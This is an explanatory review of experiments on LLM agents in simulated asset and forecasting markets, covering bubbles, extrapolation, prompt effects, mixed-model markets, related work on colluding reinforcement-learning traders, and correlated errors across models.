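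Two models were tested in both studies, and each scored about 35 times higher in one than in the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score went from 0.54 to 18.5, and GPT-4o's from 0.79 to 27.6. The asset and the number of traders were the same, so the cause must lie in the number of rounds, the wording or other details of the setup. One possible cause is that Henning and colleagues' instructions warn twice that shares bought above 14 near the end may be redeemed at a loss, but neither study tested this. The comparison shows that a model's score depends on the setup as well as the model, so a ranking of models from one experiment may not hold in another.

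### How the agents formed beliefs and traded on them

The agents in both studies had to forecast prices as well as trade, and wrote down their plans and lessons for later rounds. Ouyang and Sui searched these records for the habits behind the bubbles.

The agents extrapolated past price changes. When the price had risen by an extra 10% in the latest round, they forecast a return over the next ten rounds that was 4 to 6 percentage points higher. Older price changes generally mattered less. A fundamentalist who saw the price jump further above 14 would forecast a fall, because the value never changes. But extrapolating isn't necessarily a mistake, since a trader surrounded by extrapolators may forecast well by extrapolating too, as in Hommes and colleagues' market.

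The agents also acted on their forecasts. An agent whose forecast for the current round was 10 percentage points higher was 5 to 7 points more likely to be a net buyer. Ouyang and Sui contrast this with a study of human investors, whose portfolios responded only weakly to their stated expectations. The two studies measure different things, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A plausible explanation for it is that people procrastinate and pay trading costs, while an LLM agent writes its forecast and its orders in the same response, so the forecast shapes the orders. In a market of such agents, any error in their beliefs directly affects the price.

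A third habit was selling winners early, which economists call the disposition effect. Agents were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above what they had paid. Ouyang and Sui treat this as a human bias that the models picked up from their training text, but part of it may be sound judgement. They assign a purchase price of 14, the fundamental value, to the shares agents receive at the start. An agent that has bought nothing since is therefore in profit only when the price is above fundamental value, and selling is then correct. Whatever its cause, selling into a rising price slows a bubble.

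The agents' written plans suggest that many of them had identified the price as too high. Ouyang and Sui had a DeepSeek model score the plans for 20 patterns of reasoning, each from 0 to 1. When the price was above 14, scores were 0.21 higher for planning to resell to a later buyer and 0.18 higher for following momentum. This evidence is weakened because the scoring model was also given the recent returns and the price relative to the asset's value, so it could have inferred a bubble from those numbers and scored the plans accordingly.

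### Prompts that enlarged or shrank the bubbles

Ouyang and Sui then wrote two extra instructions for each of the 20 patterns, one to strengthen it and one to weaken it, and gave the same instruction to every agent in a market. The figures in their results table are almost certainly average prices. They give no units and describe the figures as reasoning scores, but those scores only run from 0 to 1, and the baseline is 16.96 in every row.

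On that reading, the agents overpriced the asset by about 3 without any extra instruction. Encouraging them to believe that "this time is different" raised the average price the most, to 22.5. Encouraging momentum trading raised it to 22.3, and encouraging agents to buy in order to resell raised it to 22.0. An instruction not to extrapolate lowered the price to 14.7, which removed about three quarters of the overpricing. Roughly eight of the 20 instructions meant to weaken the bubble had a statistically clear effect, and most of those lowered the price by between 1.5 and 2.

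The average price came closest to the guaranteed redemption price of 14 when Ouyang and Sui told agents to be more averse to losses, an instruction meant to strengthen a bias. It fell to 14.1, apparently because loss aversion kept agents from paying more than the redemption price. Instructions about herding made almost no difference. The average price was 17.1 when agents were encouraged to follow the crowd and 16.5 when they were discouraged from doing so. The agents saw past prices and trading volumes but not what any other trader had done, so extrapolation from past prices could push the price up without any copying.

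In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez Lira uses system prompts to assign LLM traders strategies such as value investing, momentum trading or market making. He finds that the mix of strategies determines whether prices overshoot or react too little.

Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require stabilising instructions in commercial trading agents. The results support the claim that instructions matter a great deal, but instructions can also destabilise a market, and a customer can just as easily ask for an agent that chases trends. The stabilising instruction is also unusually easy to follow in the laboratory, where the fundamental value is known to be 14. On a real exchange, an agent told to focus on fundamentals would have to estimate that value.

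### Fifteen models in the forecasting market

Early LLM results in the forecasting market also looked fairly calm. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, 2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could distinguish a market where high forecasts raise the price from one where they lower it, but that the agents differed from one another less than people do.

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2008 experiment with 15 models. Each market had six copies of one model and ran for 50 periods, with instructions almost identical to those given to the human participants. They count a bubble only when the price stays above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row, so a market they call bubble-free can still be overpriced. By contrast, Ouyang and Sui count any price above 14 as a bubble when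 they analyse the agents' notes.

The table shows the results. I have converted their measures of overpricing into prices.

| Traders | Runs with a bubble | Average price | Average peak price | Periods from start to peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 of 6 | 430 | 913 | 7.5 |
| OLMO3-7B-Think | 17 of 17 | 425 | 954 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 255 | 919 | 6.6 |
| Humans (2008) | 5 of 6 | 204 | 790 | 15.6 |
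| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 187 | 428 | 12.7 |
| o3 | 6 of 6 | 145 | 810 | 8.2 |
| Seven other models | none | 58 to 76 | 61 to 95 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | none | 61 | 61 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | none | 60 | 60 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | none | 60 | 60 | – |

Five of the 15 models formed bubbles at least some of the time. Three others, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, forecast the fundamental value or very close to it. The remaining seven were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 27B, OLMO3-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B and two small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1. They formed no bubbles, but their prices wandered around or above 60, and at least 79% of their agents made systematically biased forecasts.

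Four of the models formed bubbles more often than people, who formed them in 83% of their markets. Three of those four, especially Qwen3-14B, also inflated their bubbles about twice as fast as people did. Human bubbles took nearly 16 periods to peak and about three more to lose half their height, while Qwen3-14B's took fewer than seven periods to peak and almost nine more to lose half their height.

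Most of these bubbles grew much faster than a rational bubble, in which the gap between the price and 60 widens by 5% a period. At that rate, a gap of 5 would need more than 100 periods to reach the ceiling, while prices in the OLMO3-7B-Think market reached it in about seven.

Copies of the same model also made different forecasts. Saxena and colleagues split the forecasting error into disagreement among agents and error in their average forecast. If the price is 60 while three agents forecast 68 and three forecast 72, disagreement contributes 4 to the average squared error and the error in the average forecast contributes 100. The error in the average forecast was the larger part in four of the five models that formed bubbles. Except with Qwen3-32B, disagreement wasn't enough to change the outcome between runs, and each model formed a bubble in either every run or none.

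### Why reasoning made one model worse

Saxena and colleagues explain the three groups by how capable a model is and how aggressively it extrapolates. They measure capability by averaging scores on three tests of mathematics, science and coding. They measure extrapolation by showing every model the same gently accelerating price history and asking it to forecast the next price. On their account, weak models don't extrapolate in a sophisticated enough way to start a bubble, and strong models work out that the asset is worth 60. Models in the middle can fit a curve to the prices but don't anchor on the asset's value, and they form bubbles if they also extrapolate aggressively.

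Saxena and colleagues experimented with Qwen3-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Users can switch this reasoning off without changing anything else. Bubbles formed in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with it off. When the researchers left reasoning off but asked the model to consider quadratic and exponential trends, bubbles formed in 52% of 40 runs.

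The version of OLMO3-7B trained to reason also formed a bubble in all 17 of its runs, while the ordinary version formed none in 20. All five models that formed bubbles are reasoning models, which doesn't fit well with the view that better reasoning corrects mispricing. Qwen3-14B with reasoning could have calculated the asset's fundamental value by dividing 3 by 0.05, but it used the extra reasoning to project the price trend. That made sense under the experiment's rules, since the other five agents were doing the same.

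How a model applies its extrapolation also matters. GPT-4.1 often described non-linear trends but moderated its forecasts as the price rose, so the price in its market never surged.

### Does the middle really form the bubbles?

The upper half of the account, that sufficiently capable models are safe, has much weaker support.

OpenAI's o3, one of the company's strongest models when it came out in 2025, is a problem for the theory that the danger lies with mid-capability models. It formed a bubble in all six runs, with an average peak price of 810 for an asset worth 60. Its bubbles differed from the others in that they collapsed quickly, only one of the six grew provably faster than the rational rate, and only 22% of its agents made biased forecasts, compared with 75% for Qwen3-14B. But a price that far above the asset's value is still a bubble by any practical definition.

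Another problem is that several models recognised the experiment. Saxena and colleagues showed each model the instructions and asked where they came from. o3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 all identified the 2008 paper, and Gemini 2.5 Flash described its main result. These five models include all three that priced the asset correctly. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes cited the pricing formula in its explanations, although its instructions did not contain it. The word "laboratory" appeared 311 times in o3's 1,800 explanations.

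Saxena and colleagues argue that this leakage doesn't drive their results, because no model gave the right height for the human bubbles (most answered 100 to 300, when the peaks were near 1,000) and none reproduced the human price paths. That rules out simple copying, but a model could still have recognised a textbook exercise with a known answer of 60. The models that formed human-like bubbles without recognising the exercise, such as Qwen3-14B, are therefore more convincing evidence than the models whose markets stayed stable. The results held when Saxena and colleagues varied the models' randomness and the length of their memory, but the study kept the original numbers and story. Changing the dividend, the interest rate and the story would help to separate capability from recall of the training data.

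The capability pattern is also based on 15 models, and Saxena and colleagues identified the middle range after seeing which models formed bubbles. The share market results support the pattern only partly. Llama 3.3 70B did far better than Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size (0.05 against 113.8), and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did far better than Gemini 2.0 Flash. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4o did much worse than Qwen2.5 72B. How a developer trains and tunes a model seems to matter at least as much as its general capability.

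A capable model might also look safer in these markets than it is. An agent that forecasts 60 among five copies of itself is right because the copies forecast 60 too, but the same forecast would earn nothing among trend-followers. A market made up of a single model therefore gives little evidence of how that model would behave among traders that forecast differently.

### Newer models in a different kind of market

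All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. Henning and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, and Ouyang and Sui used models from 2024 and 2025. The newest model in the forecasting market is Gemini 3 Flash, from the end of 2025. None of the bubble experiments includes the GPT-6 models or Opus 4.8 that Robinhood's customers can now choose.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models yet studied in a comparable laboratory market: GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models traded in a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post offers and a trade happens as soon as two offers meet. Most large exchanges work this way.

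The experiment copies one that Smith ran with people in 1962. Each of the 11 buyers has a private maximum price and each of the 11 sellers has a private minimum. Both sets of limits range from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. At $2.00, six buyers are willing to buy and six sellers are willing to sell, so theory predicts six trades at that price, with total gains of $7.50. The traders don't know this price, and the experiment tests whether trading reveals it. Each market ran for five rounds of up to 300 turns, and in each turn a randomly chosen agent could post an offer.

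| Traders | Share of possible gains, round 1 | Share of possible gains, round 5 | Trades in round 5 | Price dispersion in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 91% | 6.2 | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 72% | 4.1 | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 67% | 3.5 | 15.6% |
| Humans (1962) | – | – | 6 | 3.5% |

Price dispersion is the typical distance of trades from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. No model matched the human traders, but the smallest came closest, and only its prices settled down roughly as theirs did. Gemini 3.1 Pro captured a smaller share of the gains in the last round than in the first.

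The larger GPT-5.4 did badly because its agents were reluctant to make concessions. They usually improved on the best offer by one cent, waited for the other side to do the same, and rarely accepted an offer until the gap between buyers and sellers had almost closed. Many rounds ended before that happened. GPT-5.4 mini's buyers made larger concessions, with nearly 40% of their improvements exceeding 25 cents, so more trades went through. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agents were willing to close gaps of about 50 cents, so they traded more often than GPT-5.4's agents, but at widely scattered prices.

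Struski and colleagues caution that they didn't design the experiment to test the effect of model size, and three models from two companies are too few to determine it. A longer limit on each round would probably have helped GPT-5.4. The goods in this market also last for only one round, so nobody can buy them to resell, and the results provide no direct evidence about bubbles.

The average price of GPT-5.4's trades in each round was between $1.82 and $2.13, close to the right price, but its agents completed only 2 to 4 of the 6 trades that should have happened. A market full of such agents could have sensible prices but poor liquidity, making it hard to sell anything quickly.

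## What happens when different models trade together

Robinhood's customers can connect models from more than one company, and their agents trade against people, funds and older algorithms. A model that prices an asset correctly among copies of itself may therefore meet traders who misprice it. Researchers have run only a few experiments on such mixed markets, and in them capable models often stopped forecasting fundamental value once the other traders were following a trend.

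### Why a fundamentalist gives up

Consider again the forecasting market with six traders, a fundamental value of 60 and a reward that falls to zero at an error of 7. Suppose five traders forecast 100 and one forecasts 60. The average forecast is 93.3, so the price is

(93.3 + 3) / 1.05 = 91.7.

The fundamentalist is right about the asset's value but misses the price by almost 32 and earns nothing. The other five traders miss by about 8 and also earn nothing, but they start earning again as soon as they lower their forecasts below 94. The fundamentalist earns nothing until those forecasts drop below 69.

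The sixth trader's best forecast is the one that matches the price it helps to create. If x is that forecast, then

x = ((5 × 100 + x) / 6 + 3) / 1.05,

which gives 97.7. The trader would earn the full 1,300 points for it. Whatever the other five forecast, the best reply lies about 94% of the way from 60 to their number. Knowing the asset's value is therefore nearly useless for earning points, and knowing what the others will forecast is worth a great deal.

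A trader who kept forecasting 60 anyway would earn little but would steady the market. When all six traders extrapolate, the threshold for a runaway price is 1.05 times the last rise. The threshold is higher when some of them always forecast 60.

| Trend-followers | Traders who always forecast 60 | Multiple of the last rise needed for a runaway price |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.26 |
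| 4 | 2 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.15 |

Trend-followers who forecast prices by adding twice the last rise to the latest price can inflate a bubble when two fundamentalists stick to their strategy, but not when three do. Market stability therefore depends heavily on whether capable models keep trading on fundamentals when doing so reduces their earnings.

### Six models in one market

Saxena and colleagues put six different models into one forecasting market. On their own, Qwen3-14B and OLMO3-7B-Think always form bubbles, Gemma 3 27B and a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 make biased forecasts without forming bubbles, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash stay at or near 60. They ran this market 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the models' random choices.

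| What the price did over 50 periods | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Bubble, with most of the volatility in the first half | 30% |
| Bubble, with volatility throughout and usually several bubbles | 10% |
| Bubble after a fairly calm first 25 periods | 12% |
| No bubble, but noticeable swings | 18% |
| No bubble, and a price mostly at or near 60 | 30% |

Bubbles formed in 26 of the 50 runs, or 52% (roughly 38% to 65% with the margin of error). Two of the six models form bubbles on their own, so if the mixture had behaved like the average of its members, the figure would have been about a third. Even the low end of the range is above that, so this mixture was less stable than its members' separate records would suggest.

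It was also much harder to predict than most of the single-model markets. With the same six models and the same instructions, the price could stay at 60 or rise more than tenfold. Early calm was a poor guide to how a run would end. Fifteen runs stayed calm to the end and six formed a bubble after 25 calm periods, but all 21 looked calm at the halfway point.

The two fundamentalist models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, must have changed their forecasts during the bubbles. Forecasts were capped at 1,000, so the price could not have passed about 660 if both had kept forecasting 60, but it went well above that. The forecasting errors also show that the models moved together to some extent. The error in the average forecast, which all six traders share, made up 41% of the total squared error, and disagreement among the traders made up the rest.

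Saxena and colleagues attribute the varied outcomes to the differences between the models, but they don't show what determines how a particular run turns out. One plausible explanation is that the first few prices matter a lot. If they barely move, Qwen3-14B and OLMO3-7B-Think have no trend to extrapolate, and the fundamentalists keep earning points. If they rise, the fundamentalists start to lose points and switch strategies, leaving nothing to slow the rise. This explains the late bubbles less well, unless a small random movement was enough to start a trend in an otherwise quiet market.

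### Five trend-followers and a newcomer

Saxena and colleagues built a more predictable market to see how the switch happens. It had five Qwen3-14B traders and one trader running either Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 mini.

| Sixth trader | Its points per period | Points per period of each Qwen3-14B trader | Periods from start to peak | Periods to lose half the peak price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
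| Gemini 3 Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Both newcomers, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, started by forecasting the fundamental value of 60 and stopped when the announced prices kept differing from their forecasts. GPT-5 mini changed in stages, first blending 60 with the price trend and later only extrapolating the trend. Gemini 3 Flash soon began to reason about how the other traders made their forecasts, then predicted their next ones and set its own accordingly. This strategy earned it two thirds more than GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Flash also earned more than the Qwen3-14B traders around it, while GPT-5 mini earned less than those around it.

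Gemini's approach also made the bubbles sharper, mostly because the crash was faster. The price lost half its height in 5.9 periods instead of 8.6. GPT-5 mini delayed the peak by nearly three periods, and Saxena and colleagues describe the model as dampening volatility. The stabilizing effect was modest, since every market with five Qwen3-14B traders still formed a bubble, whichever model was the sixth trader.

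Gemini may have succeeded partly because it remembered the pricing formula from the original study, which Qwen3-14B showed no sign of knowing. A trader who knows that the price is an average of everyone's forecasts has an obvious reason to predict those forecasts. An agent on a stock exchange has no such formula to remember. Gemini still earned only 41% of the maximum, so it was far from the perfect reply in the earlier example.

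Economists had described this sort of switching long before LLMs. In the models that Brock and Hommes developed in the 1990s, traders choose between a few simple forecasting rules and drift toward whichever has recently done better. If T is the recent payoff from following the trend and F the payoff from forecasting fundamental value, then

share of trend-followers = e^(βT) / (e^(βT) + e^(βF)),

where β measures how strongly traders respond to the difference. Suppose trend-following has just earned 1.2 (in thousands of points) and forecasting 60 has earned nothing. With β = 2, 92% of traders follow the trend in the next period. Their forecasts then push the price further up, which makes the trend-following rule look even better. The loop reverses when the price stops rising.

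Humans switch as well. Saxena and colleagues mention a participant in an experiment published in 2005 who forecast the fundamental value for four periods and then began to follow the trend. The two LLMs switched without being given a rule for it. They were told that accuracy determined their earnings, and each new prompt included their latest earnings.

### Two models trading shares

A lone fundamentalist cannot profit from being right in the forecasting market, but it can in the share market, because the organisers buy back every share for 14 at the end. A trader who sells a share for 20 with ten rounds to go and keeps the money in cash at 5% ends up with 32.6. Holding the share yields 22.8 on average, including interest on the dividends.

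Ouyang and Sui ran this market with 24 traders, half on one model and half on another. They report each model's average mispricing score across its mixed markets, but not the score of each pair. Mixing models brought the highest and lowest scores closer together. Five of the six models that scored below 1 in single-model markets did worse in mixed ones. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 0.001 to 2.0, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.05 to 8.3. Five of the six that scored above 18 did better, including GPT-4o mini (from 106 to 53) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (from 18.5 to 2.4). Llama 3.1 70B, which did worst alone, improved only from 114 to 100.

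The average score over all 14 models fell from 25.4 to 19.8. This drop is less impressive than it looks, because the score squares the gap between the price and 14. Suppose one model trades at 14 on its own and another at 24. Their scores are 0 and 100, an average of 50. A mixed market that settled halfway, at 19, would score 25. Mixing a bubble-prone model with others can therefore lower the average score considerably without any model correcting the price.

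Ouyang and Sui say that pairing DeepSeek V3 with GPT-4o mini gave much less mispricing than GPT-4o mini produced alone, but that some other pairs were about as overpriced as their worse member. They suggest that speculative agents can pull rational ones into overvaluation. Another reason is that fundamentalists can run out of shares, because the trading rules don't let them sell shares they don't own. Twelve fundamentalists start with 48 shares between them, and the other twelve traders start with 1,200 units of cash between them, enough to buy all 48 shares at 25 each. After that, the fundamentalists would have no shares left to sell to push the price down.

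Henning and colleagues also ran markets with a mix of models, which they call a "battle royale". In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), another version of their study, they report that prices in these markets typically stayed near fundamental value. This fits their single-model results, which were also fairly calm, but it provides little evidence about what happens when one of the models tends to form bubbles.

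### Agents that keep to their instructions

GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were free to change strategy because their instructions only asked them to forecast accurately. Lopez Lira instead gives each agent a role, often in one short sentence. His simulated market is closer to a real exchange than the others because agents can place orders at a chosen price or trade immediately at the best price available, and unfilled orders stay in the order book for later rounds. The asset pays an expected dividend of 1.40 a round and the interest rate is 5%, so the asset is worth 28.

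To test whether agents correct a wrong price, Lopez Lira starts some markets at 56, twice the value, and others at half the value. One bubble test uses two ordinary investors, two optimists and two market makers over 15 rounds. In one market that starts at 56, the price drops to 28 in the first round, which leaves little to correct. An agent in that market, told to act as a speculator, divides 1.40 by 0.05 to get a value of 28. It sees a market price of 29, expects the price to stay there and offers to sell 1,000 shares at 29.50.

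The agents followed their roles even when doing so lost them money, and Lopez Lira concludes that LLMs don't try to make money unless someone tells them to. This seems to contradict Saxena and colleagues, whose models dropped a losing strategy. The instructions probably account for the difference. An agent told to earn as much as possible has a reason to abandon value investing when it stops being profitable, but one told to be a value investor is supposed to stick with it.

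A market could therefore have stubborn fundamentalists if enough customers asked for them. Their agents would lose out for as long as a bubble lasted, though, and the customers could rewrite the instructions at any time. Lopez Lira points out that the best instruction depends on what the other agents have been told. If most agents follow trends, a customer who wants short-term profit will be tempted to ask for a trend-follower too.

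### How informed traders can profit from starting a trend

The capable traders described so far joined a trend that others started, but informed traders can also profit by starting one. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann set out the theory in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (1990), in response to an old argument, usually credited to Milton Friedman, that speculators can make money only by buying low and selling high, which steadies prices.

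A simplified version of their model has an asset whose value is about to rise from 60 to 66. Speculators learn this one period before everyone else. Other traders sell when the price is above the value they know about. Trend-followers ignore value and buy after the price rises. For each 1 the price has risen, they buy enough to push it up by another 0.5.

If there were no speculators, the price would go to 66 when the news came out and stay there. Now suppose the speculators buy early and bid the price up to 66. Trend-followers see a rise of 6 and buy in the next period, which would push the price to 69. It therefore pays to buy at 66 and sell at 69, and speculators compete for this profit until the early price has risen to the point where it disappears. That price, p, satisfies

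p = 66 + 0.5 × (p − 60),

so p = 72. In the next period the trend-followers buy at 72, and the speculators sell to them. The speculators even sell shares they have borrowed, because they know that the asset is worth 66. The price then falls to 66, and the trend-followers bear the loss.

The good news was worth 6, but the price rose by 12. It would have risen by 24 if trend-followers had pushed the price up by 0.75 for each 1 of past rise. The overshoot came from well-informed speculators who knew how the other traders would react. They made no mistake, and everyone's information was accurate.

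This mechanism needs trend-followers who keep trading after they lose. Such traders should eventually run out of money or learn, but new customers with new agents could replace them. Ouyang and Sui found that LLM agents extrapolate past price changes and trade on the resulting forecasts. If agents like these made up a large part of a market, a better-informed trader would have the kind of counterparty that De Long and colleagues describe.

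### AI speculators that plan ahead

Speculators in the 1990 model act separately, but a small group could earn more by coordinating. Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School and Yan Ji of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology recently studied whether trading programs can learn to do this without communicating. Their programs are not LLM agents but use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of the profit it expects from every action in every situation. If an entry is 10 and the action now brings 20, a program that gives new experience a weight of 10% changes the entry to 11. The programs try many random actions at first and fewer as their tables improve.

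In their earlier paper, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji let several such programs trade on private information about an asset's value. If all of them trade aggressively, their orders move the price and reduce one another's profits. The programs learned to trade less aggressively, as a cartel would, and earned higher profits than they would have under competition.

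In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) reports that trading programs came to collude in two ways. When random trading was light, the programs learned to punish one another. If one traded too aggressively, the price crossed a threshold and the others responded by trading aggressively too. When random trading was heavy, a few bad experiences put the programs off aggressive trading for good, even where it would have been profitable. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". At levels in between, the programs did not collude. Under both kinds of collusion, the market became less liquid and prices became less informative.

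These programs only react to what has happened. In the follow-up paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), the programs also have a planning module that predicts how today's trade will affect later situations. The market in that paper has three main groups. Positive-feedback investors buy after the price rises and sell after it falls. Arbitrageurs trade against mispricing but have limited means. A small number of informed speculators can trade together to push the price away from the asset's value and then unwind their positions at the others' expense.

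Dou gives two reasons why such a plan is hard to sustain. First, the speculators' incentives change along the way. Suppose two speculators have pushed the price from 60 to 80 and intend to sell together. Whoever sells first might get 80 and the other only 70, so each wants to sell a little early. If both foresee this, neither has much reason to start pushing the price up. Second, punishment is weak when no large bubble has formed, because a speculator who breaks the pattern then has little to lose.

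In the simulations, the planning programs overcame both obstacles and learned a more elaborate form of the price-trigger rule without communicating. When the underlying value rose, they bought together and drove the price above it, then sold as the price returned. Their profits came from the feedback investors' losses. In his slides, Goldstein (2026) describes the end of this pattern as a "crash-like reversal". He reports that the simpler, reactive programs did not trade this way. The planning programs can also profit from a fall by pushing the price below the underlying value and buying back.

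The result depends on the assumptions about the other traders. Dou reports that the programs settle on the destabilising strategies when feedback trading is strong, so they would have less to exploit in a market with few trend-followers. The feedback investors in the model also do not learn from their losses. If they did, as the speculators learn from their profits, these strategies would probably become less profitable over time. Real arbitrageurs may have more money than those in the model, although they too can run short during a bubble.

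Goldstein argues that such experiments are quite credible guides to real markets because AI agents, unlike people, don't know whether they are in a laboratory. That is true of a program that consists of a table of numbers, but not of LLMs, several of which recognised the forecasting experiment from its instructions. Even if agents don't know they are in a laboratory, the simulated market may not resemble a real one. A program learns whatever strategy is profitable in the market it trains in, and a real exchange has far more traders, whose strategies keep changing. Goldstein describes both papers as work in progress.

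None of these studies put planning speculators in a market with LLM trend-followers. The combination seems worth testing, since one line of research has produced programs that exploit trend-followers and the other has produced agents that follow trends. Gemini 3 Flash came closest, by predicting other models' forecasts and profiting from them. But it earned points for accuracy, not for selling at the top, so it had no incentive to start a bubble.

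### Different models, similar strategies

Different models in a market may still use the same strategy. In Saxena and colleagues' mixture, the pay rule gave all six models the same reason to follow a trend once it had begun, and two models that priced the asset perfectly on their own still followed it. Diversity steadies the price when some traders keep trading on value while they are losing money. They need a reason to keep going, such as a guaranteed redemption price or a firm instruction, and enough cash and shares to last until the price turns.

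One mixture can show that this may fail, but not how often. The 15 models could form 5,005 different six-model markets, and Saxena and colleagues tested one. They chose it to include two models of each type, so it can't separate the effect of having six different models from that of having two that form bubbles. A better test would replace the four calmer models with four copies of Gemini 3 Flash. If bubbles still formed in about half the runs, the number of different models would matter less than the presence of a few strong trend-followers. Varying the number of trend-followers from one to five would show how many a market can have before bubbles form, and whether the change is gradual or sudden.

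Every forecast in that market also counts for one sixth of the average, however badly its forecaster has done. In a real market, traders who ride a rising price have more money to trade with as it rises, and fund managers who stay out may lose clients. Fundamentalists could then have the least influence when the price is furthest from value, so a market with fixed weights may make them look more effective than they would be in a real one.

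## Do more capable models make the same mistakes?

Mixing different models steadies a price only to the extent that their mistakes differ. In Saxena and colleagues' market of six models, the traders shared a large part of their error. Several groups have measured how much LLMs' mistakes overlap, and most find more overlap among stronger models. In the work closest to trading, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) argue that improving each model can make the whole market riskier.

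### Splitting a trade into two parts

Ross and colleagues divide every order into a part that corrects mispricing and a remainder. Suppose a share trades at 100 and is worth 120, a gap of 20. An agent that usually buys 1.5 shares for each 1 of gap would buy 30. If it buys 34 this time, the remainder, or residual, is 4:

order = λ × gap + residual.

Here λ is the agent's usual response to the gap, estimated by regressing its orders on the gap. The residual therefore averages zero and has no linear relationship with the gap.

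The residual includes anything else that influenced the agent, such as a recent price trend, an analyst's comment, a shortage of cash or randomness. It isn't necessarily a mistake, because the agent may have had good reasons for it. Its effect on the price depends on the other traders' residuals. If one agent buys 4 shares too many and another buys 4 too few, they cancel out, but if every agent buys 4 too many, the price moves away from the asset's value.

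### The error that more traders cannot remove

Suppose there are N traders, each with a residual of variance σ², and any two residuals have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average residual adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, then divides by N²:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The term (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks as more traders join, but ρσ², the risk floor, stays the same.

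Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The table compares that with traders whose residuals are independent.

| Number of traders | Variance of the average residual, correlated | Variance if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 8 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.000002 |

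The typical size of the average residual is the square root of its variance. Going from one trader to 10,000 reduces this size by only 31% when the traders' residuals are correlated, compared with 99% when they are independent. In the correlated case, nearly all of the possible reduction comes from the first eight traders.

To check the formula, Ross and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of two to eight models from their data, and the variances closely followed the predicted curve. This is weak confirmation, because the formula follows from algebra and holds for almost any data with that average correlation. Ross and colleagues say a test with larger populations is still needed.

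### Seven models and 64 scenarios

These figures come from an experiment in which seven LLMs each responded to 64 trading scenarios that differed in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per model in each scenario, removed the part that the gap explained, and correlated the remainder for each of the 21 pairs of models.

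They then tested whether a pair's correlation depended on the two models' average capability and on whether the same company made both. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and with Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated residuals on both measures (p ≤ 0.001). Average capability and having the same maker together explained 47% to 58% of the variation between pairs, but having the same maker was not a significant predictor.

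Ross and colleagues' data can't support their conclusion that using models from more companies doesn't address the main cause of correlated failures. They list capability scores for eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but the experiment used only seven. Whichever model they left out, only three of the 21 pairs came from the same company, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

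The evidence on capability is also weaker than the p-values suggest. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model shifts six data points, and the effective sample size is closer to seven than to 21. A better test would shuffle the capability scores among the seven models and count how many of the 5,040 possible orderings produce a relationship at least as strong. GPT-5.4 nano's MMLU-Pro score of 35.6% also looks wrong, because the model has the third-highest Arena rating of the eight and the older GPT-5 nano scores 77.2% on MMLU-Pro.

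### Higher correlation with the same floor

Correlation can rise with capability while the risk floor stays the same, because weak models tend to answer less consistently, and this random variation lowers the measured correlation between their answers.

Suppose every model's residual has a shared part with a variance of 0.010, plus noise of its own with a variance of 0.020 in weak models and 0.005 in strong ones. Two weak models then have a correlation of 0.010/0.030 = 0.33, and two strong ones have a correlation of 0.010/0.015 = 0.67. The correlation doubles, but the floor on the variance of the average residual stays at 0.010, because ρσ² is the variance of the shared part. With any finite number of traders, the variance of the average residual is also smaller for strong models.

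Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the floor rises only if the increase in correlation outweighs the fall in variance. But they report a single floor for all the models together. To support the claim in their title, they would need to compare the floor for strong models with the floor for weak ones.

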